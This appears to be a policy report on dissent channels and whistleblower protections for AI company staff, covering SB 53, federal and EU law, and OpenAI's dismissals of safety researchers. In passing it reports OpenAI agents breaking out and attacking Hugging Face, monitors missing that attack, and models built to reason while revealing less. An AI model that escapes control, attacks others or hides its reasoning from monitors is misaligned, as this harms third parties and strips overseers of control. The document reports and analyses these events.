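3. The official responsible for the document replies in writing, and either changes the draft or explains why not.
4. The form travels with the draft through the approval chain, so managers see the objection and the reply together. They can still issue the document.

Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion under Management Directive 10.159:

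1. She normally discusses the problem with her managers first. She then describes in writing the agency's position, her own, and what could go wrong if the agency is mistaken.
2. A senior manager appoints a review panel, usually of three people who did not work on the original decision. She can propose candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel interviews her, studies the evidence and writes a report with recommendations.
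4. The senior manager decides and gives her the reasons in writing.
5. She can appeal to a higher official, usually the executive who runs the agency's staff. When the case is over, she can ask the agency to publish the file.

The agency has roughly 3,000 staff, who file only a few of these opinions each year. A single success rate would be misleading, because a panel can reject an engineer's main conclusion and still recommend changes to the agency's guidance.

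The best-known case concerned the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there, argued in 2013 that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He thought it should shut down until its operator showed that the equipment would survive. The panel disagreed, the agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck got an expert review and a written answer, and the public could read both his objection and the agency's response.

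But employees who have a right to object may still be afraid to use it. In a 2018 internal study of reprisal, the NRC found that some employees who had raised differing views believed their careers had suffered, and that others were reluctant to speak up. The NRC's employees were civil servants, and the agency had run a dissent programme for decades, so an AI company should not expect a new procedure to reassure its staff quickly.

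### NASA after Columbia

A piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email strongly objecting to the failure to get the images, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. Consultants who surveyed NASA's staff a year later found that employees still did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management.

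NASA later wrote a path for formal dissent into its rules for managing spaceflight programmes. Under these rules, a member of a team may agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent. If she dissents:

1. She and the people she disagrees with write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's reasoning and each side's recommendation.
2. They present it to the next level of management.
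3. That manager decides and records the reasons, and the dissenter gets a copy.
4. If she is still not satisfied, she can go up another level, and eventually to NASA's administrator.

The second of the three options lets an engineer record disagreement without escalating it. This gives engineers less reason to stay silent about moderate doubts and lets managers tell those doubts from serious ones. The joint document also stops each side from arguing against a distorted version of the other's position.

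Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both openly recommended against the launch because more foam might come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men did not appeal. They thought the risk was too high, not that an accident was likely, so Discovery's safe return doesn't prove them wrong.

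### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel since 1971, when many of them opposed the Vietnam War. Employees who cannot get a disagreement over foreign policy heard by ordinary means can send a message, alone or with colleagues, to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state. Under the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the office distributes the message to senior officials, acknowledges it within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules also forbid reprisals.

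Diplomats have used the channel for both expert warnings and mass protests. Fifty-one of them urged military strikes against the Syrian government in 2016, but President Obama did not change his policy. In 2017, around a thousand signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go", which undercut the promise of no reprisals.

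In July 2021, 23 employees at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The next day, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, probably too soon for the warning to have prompted the announcement. Kabul fell in August. The warning did little to prevent the chaos that followed, but Congress later used it to question the secretary of state about what he had known.

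These messages are supposed to stay inside the government, but several of the most famous ones have leaked. A company that copied the channel would face the same risk, especially if hundreds of staff signed a message. Signatures show how many staff share a view, but an argument from two people who ran the tests may be better evidence about a model.

### A disputed model evaluation under the nuclear rules

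Suppose the tester's colleagues, who she thinks gave up too early, have drafted a report concluding that their model falls below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk. She believes the model would have helped a novice make a known pathogen if the team had used better tools and spent another week trying.

Under a non-concurrence process, she would refuse to endorse the draft and write down which methods her colleagues had not tried, what she expected those methods to reveal, and what result would change her mind. Her manager would comment, and the head of biological testing would then have to extend the tests, revise the conclusion or explain in writing why the existing evidence was good enough. The SAG and the chief executive would receive the objection and the reply with the report. OpenAI could still launch the model, but the chief executive could not later say that all the testers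 had agreed.

If OpenAI went ahead with the launch, the employee could file the equivalent of a Differing Professional Opinion. Three experts from outside the project, one of them from her list, would repeat the disputed tests and report to an executive who had not approved the launch. She could appeal to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The second procedure would usually be too slow to affect the launch. OpenAI began releasing its Astra model two days after rating it Critical, whereas such a panel may need months. The panel's findings could still lead OpenAI to restrict the model or to test the next one properly. They would come too late if the company had published the model's weights, because it cannot take those back. Before an irreversible release, the company would need to wait for the panel or find a much faster one.

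More basically, the comparison also fails because NRC engineers do not work for the plants they regulate. If Peck had won, another organisation would have lost the revenue from Diablo Canyon, whereas the tester's own employer loses money if she wins. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so she, her manager, the panel and the executive who decides may lose money too. An all-internal panel could be competent and honest and still lean towards release.

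Nuclear engineers also have a licence and detailed technical standards on which to base their objections. Peck could compare the predicted shaking with what the licence allowed. The tester has no agreed figure for how many attempts are enough, so her panel would have to decide on the standard as well as the facts.

NASA is a closer match in that it builds and flies its own spacecraft and its managers face schedule pressure. But it does not sell shares, and Congress can demand its records. An AI company could make up for some of these differences by letting the SSC choose the panel and including outside experts who own no shares in the company. It could also promise to publish a redacted file, as the NRC can when an objector asks.

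## What does the law protect when an employee objects?

American law gives much stronger protection to an employee who reports that her company broke a law than to one who warns that it is about to do something dangerous but legal. Most private employment in the United States is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish an employee for making a report that qualifies as a "protected disclosure".

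No single federal law covers all whistleblowers. In private companies, separate laws protect employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on investors. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. It protects an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but not a tester at OpenAI. Few laws forbid the release of a dangerous AI model, so the tester's most serious warnings may be about something legal.

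### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Many of the agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI could put pressure on them through their equity, which made up much of their pay. Employees received units that entitled them to a share of future profits and that "vested", or became theirs, over several years. The company's documents let it cancel even vested units if a departing employee refused to sign. It could also exclude former employees from the sales where they could turn units into cash.

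Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing the clause. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual.

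Even if OpenAI never used the clause, employees who stood to lose most of their savings had good reason to keep quiet. Press coverage, rather than a court or regulator, made the company withdraw it.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

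1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise these concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

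Companies have a reasonable objection to the fourth request. Employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and a published description of a dangerous capability might help someone use it. Legislators have since adopted parts of the first two requests, but no American law gives AI employees a general right to warn the public.

### What SB 53 protects

California went furthest, with the Labor Code amendments in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain warnings, or make or enforce a contract that prevents those warnings. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from the theft of a model's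 weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

Covered employees can report two things. One is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, for example if the company ignores its own safety framework. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that comes from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

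- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Damage doesn't include a fall in the company's share price or a danger from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.

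The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but she doesn't have to be right. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this standard as friendly to whistleblowers but warns that the size of the required harm could deter them. Nobody can easily calculate whether an unfamiliar risk would kill 49 people or 51. A model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify, and neither would one that carried out an enormous cyberattack on a human's instructions.

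Suppose an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's agents might break out and attack another company, as they did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether existing law would have protected her if she had told the government. Under SB 53, she would have needed reason to expect a disaster much larger than this attack. She could have argued that agents capable of one break-in might cause far more damage in another, but a court might have found that too speculative.

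Under SB 53, an employee can make a protected report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to report to the company first. But the list leaves out journalists and the public, so SB 53 would not have secured Kokotajlo's freedom to criticise OpenAI publicly.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

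Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

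For catastrophic dangers, this goes further than OpenAI's policy, which promises only to follow up and tell the employee when its review is over. It also means directors learn of a warning without having to ask. But if an employee reports in early January, the company could wait until late March to tell the directors, and by then it might have released the model.

An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that she could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and still fall outside the anti-retaliation rule.

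If the company punishes a covered employee for her report, she can sue. She must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. For example, OpenAI might dismiss her two months after her report and blame careless handling of files. If she showed that the report contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as dismissals of other people for the same mistake. This rule matters because managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for speaking up.

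She can also ask the court for a temporary order, such as one giving her back her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Kokotajlo had nearly 200 times that $10,000 maximum at stake. The cost and publicity of an employee's lawsuit deter retaliation more than the state's penalty does.

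### Who the California law leaves out

It is not yet clear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The definition might extend to everyone who protects a model's weights from theft, or only to the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects it to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

Suppose a product engineer who has no responsibility for risk discovers that a model gives useful instructions for a biological weapon. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 doesn't protect her when she writes to the attorney general. If the company has skipped a test that its framework requires, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects her, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. Skipping the test is a violation because SB 53 made the framework legally binding.

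Contractors are in a worse position because neither section mentions them, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company could claim to be employees. California's strict test for independent contractors would help them, because it applies throughout the Labor Code and requires the company to prove that a worker is not an employee.

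SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation. It also leaves out family members. LawAI considers this a serious omission in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and one might stay silent to protect the other's job.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's activity is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 victims, and it also covers former employees and individual contractors. A worker can report to a supervisor or a public body, but she must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to the public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent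 and serious. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, staff will also be able to report a developer's breach of that Act as illegal activity.

Illinois and New York are both exceptions among states that mostly protect reports of illegality, though Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only one. Since 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it lists board members among the people who may receive them. Illinois also has a frontier AI safety law, so a report that a developer broke it would qualify as a report of illegality.

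Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California. A researcher there generally can't choose New York or Illinois law just because it suits her better.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The protection extends to contractors, shareholders, former staff, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish in the whistleblower's place. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and employers must prove that any later punishment had another justification. Whistleblowers can go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

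The Directive covers reports of breaches rather than dangers, but this distinction matters less than it does in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a company that ignores a danger may be committing a breach.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer the office's questions through an encrypted mailbox. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report, but the Directive probably wouldn't protect her job, because it takes effect through the employment laws of EU countries. Google DeepMind's main office is in London, where British law separately protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

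### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide when they report violations of federal law, security failures that might let foreign entities obtain AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security.

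Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. She also would not have to predict more than 50 deaths. But the bill refers to a failure to respond. If a tester raises a danger for the first time, the company hasn't yet failed to respond to it, so her employer might argue that the bill does not cover her.

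Under the bill, an employee could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary. If she suffered retaliation, she would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not act. She could win her job back and double her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, and companies could not use agreements signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

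In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. Congress had not agreed on that bill by mid-November either, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections.

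Congress could also override some of California's rules. According to the office of Lori Trahan, its co-author, the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been working on a version that would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive because they are stricter, or because they are in the Labor Code and a court might treat them as employment law.

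### What changes when a developer is listed

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its staff gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft already had. The Act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, several other kinds of fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules.

An employee who warns that her company has misled investors about a model's danger may be reporting fraud, but a warning about the danger alone isn't enough. Suppose Anthropic told investors that its safeguards stopped nearly all attempts to misuse a model, and a tester knew that they had failed half the time. If she reasonably believed that this misled shareholders about something important to them, the law could protect her for reporting it to her supervisor, the SEC or a member of Congress. The number of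 people the model might kill would not affect that protection. She would have a much weaker case if Anthropic had told investors nothing about those safeguards.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffers retaliation has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The US Supreme Court made these cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) by ruling that she doesn't have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate. She must prove only that her report contributed to the employer's decision to treat her worse, though the employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the report.

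In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can also protect people who work for a listed company's contractors. An evaluator at a firm hired by a listed developer might therefore be able to sue that firm if it dismissed her for reporting that the developer had lied to investors. Lower courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for whistleblowers. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The law also entitles employees who suffer retaliation to double back pay, but only if they reported to the SEC before the retaliation. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

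Some of these rules also apply to unlisted companies such as OpenAI, because they sell shares to investors. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had done this. The rule would not protect a former employee who wanted to criticise the company in a newspaper.

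### One researcher, four reports

This section returns to the example of a tester who works for OpenAI in San Francisco and thinks her colleagues gave up too early on getting dangerous biological answers out of a model. The table shows whether California law protects her if nobody broke a rule, and whether it does if her colleagues skipped a test that OpenAI's safety framework requires. Both cases assume that she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the model could help someone kill more than 50 people.

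| She reports to | Danger, but no broken rule | Skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes |
| The board's safety committee | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No | No |

Her manager has authority over her, so SB 53 covers the first report. OpenAI might object that he already knew the test results, or that reporting problems was her job. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. The section also expressly covers reports that are part of an employee's job. SB 53 has no such wording, but it covers only people whose work is to deal with these risks, so its protection would be nearly worthless if it excluded reports made as part of that work.

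Her protection also depends on what she writes. If she writes "We should have tested for another week", she is criticising a method, and OpenAI could argue that she has not identified a danger. She is better protected if she explains what she thinks the model can do, why she thinks so, and how many people it could harm.

The law is least clear about reports to the committee that can halt the release. Directors are not usually employees, so the committee's members would have to count as people "with authority over" the employee. Those who also sit on the board of OpenAI's business have a fairly good claim to that authority. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, so OpenAI could argue that they have no authority over its staff. The employee would reply that people who can stop a launch have authority over those who work on it. No court appears to have decided this.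 She can largely avoid the problem by sending the report to her manager at the same time.

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general but doesn't name any other state official. If nobody has broken a rule, a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports under the same law, might not be protected. If the employee is reporting a skipped test, section 1102.5 would protect a report to any government agency. SB 53 also doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI notes that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

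If an employee warns the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, he may not be able to do much. LawAI thinks he has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. His November suit against OpenAI suggests that he may be able to use public nuisance law instead, if the courts accept that approach. He can also pass the employee's report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

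California's whistleblower laws do not cover reports to METR, Apollo Research or any other outside evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged disclosures to an outside safety organisation, but said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Under SB 53, proving a safety motive would do little to help a researcher in their position, because outside evaluators are not on the law's list of recipients for protected reports.

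If OpenAI had authorised the tester to speak to an embedded assessor, she would not be breaching confidentiality by doing so. But SB 53 wouldn't forbid her manager from punishing her for what she told the assessor. Federal labour law might protect her if she acted with colleagues.

### Trade secrets

Test results, successful attack prompts and model weights can all be trade secrets, so the tester also risks a lawsuit if she discloses them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester would have this immunity if she told the attorney general about the skipped test, but it doesn't clearly cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

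SB 53 partly fills that gap, because OpenAI can't enforce a contract that prevents her from making the report. A trade-secret claim would then be difficult, since it would normally require that she broke a duty of confidence. However, SB 53 grants no express immunity, and no court appears to have ruled on how the two laws interact. The EU's Directive is clearer, because it makes disclosing a trade secret lawful if the reporter reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

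SB 53 also limits the disclosure of any secrets in an employee's report. The public can't obtain the report under California's public records law, and the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing it on. These limits weaken a company's argument that it must forbid such reports to protect its technology.

How she collects evidence can still get her into trouble. The federal immunity doesn't excuse her if she opens files she had no right to see, and a judge may be less sympathetic if she copies a whole folder when two pages would have proved her point. Instead of copying files, she could describe the evidence to the attorney general and tell him where to find it, since he can subpoena the company. If she isn't sure whether anyone has broken the law, she would do well to see a lawyer before she contacts anyone outside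 OpenAI.

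## What happened to employees who objected?

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

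### The researchers and their work

Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team and the other two on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. A later *Journal* article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of their last months at OpenAI.

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on the "chain of thought", the steps a reasoning model writes down before it answers. They argued that developers should preserve it because it lets people see how an AI agent reaches its decisions. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies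 to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' records. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

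Wang had signed a July open letter calling for slower AI development. All three had also criticised OpenAI or the industry on social media. "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. He added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

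Security staff called in Wang, Korbak, Balesni and others. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day they became public.

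The researchers describe the reasons they heard as follows:

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, and OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt |
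| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting; she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and she reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak added that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

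OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. It is therefore unclear what Wang did wrong, since she says she told nobody what the email contained.

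*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was, who received it or which of the three disclosed it.

### The open letter

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The recipients included nearly every body at OpenAI with a formal role in safety, though only the board has obvious authority over a dismissal.

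They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI's leaders had seen the letter before it drew publicity on 8 October. In a memo to staff on 7 October, a research leader "strongly" agreed with its recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI responded to the publicity on 9 October in a public statement, reproduced by Financial Express, which said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes but declined to discuss individual cases further.

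The researchers also wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", Engadget reported. Balesni later gave a narrower account, telling the *Journal* that he had discussed his proposal with one director and one senior executive, whom he did not name. OpenAI's public reply did not address the claim. Both sides could be partly right, because a director can support a proposal, and a manager can authorise a conversation about it, without approving the app or everything written there.

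### Was it a pretext?

Wiblin thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. This is some evidence of a pretext, but a single investigation can uncover different breaches by different people. A company that suspects several employees of leaking also has a practical reason to dismiss them at the same time, so that none can warn the others.

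OpenAI had let the three criticise it in public and kept them on, which is some evidence that they did not lose their jobs for criticism alone. But managers tired of the criticism might have treated a minor breach more harshly than they otherwise would have. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or kept access they no longer needed, but only OpenAI has those records.

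Many outside commentators, including some former OpenAI employees, sided with the researchers. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI declined to take a firm view until he knew what the researchers had shared and with whom. He also thought the law was probably right not to protect disclosures to private safety groups.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas immediately called the dismissals outrageous. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to outside groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Altman had until 13 November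 to reply. It is unclear whether he did, whether the board or the SSC answered the researchers' letter, and whether any of the three has gone to court.

The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

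On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the records, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. It is easier to catch an attack after studying it, so the older models might still have got past monitors built in the spring. But the replay suggests that the two employees had identified a problem OpenAI could have reduced. The *Times* report doesn't appear to suggest that they suffered for their warning, but the warning did not get them what they wanted in time.

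### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov had also spent time in safety research.

Two months later, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a memo critical of OpenAI's security with members of the board, which then "hassled leadership about security". He said leadership was very unhappy with him and human resources gave him an official warning. OpenAI dismissed him some months after the warning, and in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he recalled being told that the memo was the reason he got "a firing and not a warning".

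The alleged leak concerned a different document, a set of ideas about preparedness, safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the confidential parts and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, which summarises his account, OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028, although the Superalignment team had published a similar timetable. OpenAI also accused him of being "unforthcoming during the investigation" because he could not remember who had received the document.

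An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She said it disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. No court or outside investigator appears to have tested either account.

If Aschenbrenner's version is accurate, his memo achieved what a right to address the board is supposed to achieve, because directors learned of a problem and questioned management about it. Management also learned from their questions that somebody had bypassed it and gone to the board.

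As in the 2026 case, OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, of mishandling information, he said he had removed the secrets before sharing it, and colleagues could not check this. But the 2026 investigation began with a leak to the press, whereas Aschenbrenner had shared his document about six months before his dismissal. He also says OpenAI explicitly linked his dismissal to his objection, which none of the three researchers claims.

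### Resignations

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with leadership about OpenAI's core priorities for "quite some time" and had reached a breaking point. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that his team had also been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. As co-head of a research team, Leike had no trouble reaching executives. A dissent procedure might have got him a written answer about the shortage, but it would not have forced OpenAI to provide the computing power.

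OpenAI closed the team within days and divided its work among other groups. Later that month it set up the board committee that became the SSC. Leike's public criticism may have hastened the committee's creation, though OpenAI had other reasons to want one after the upheaval of the previous November. Leike moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that by August about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. The company had therefore lost many of the people most likely to object to its next launch.

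Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He objected to the race to build more powerful AI, and doesn't appear to have complained that Anthropic ignored or punished him. In a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Irish Times, he called his decision "a gradual emotional thing" and said "eventually it kind of snapped".

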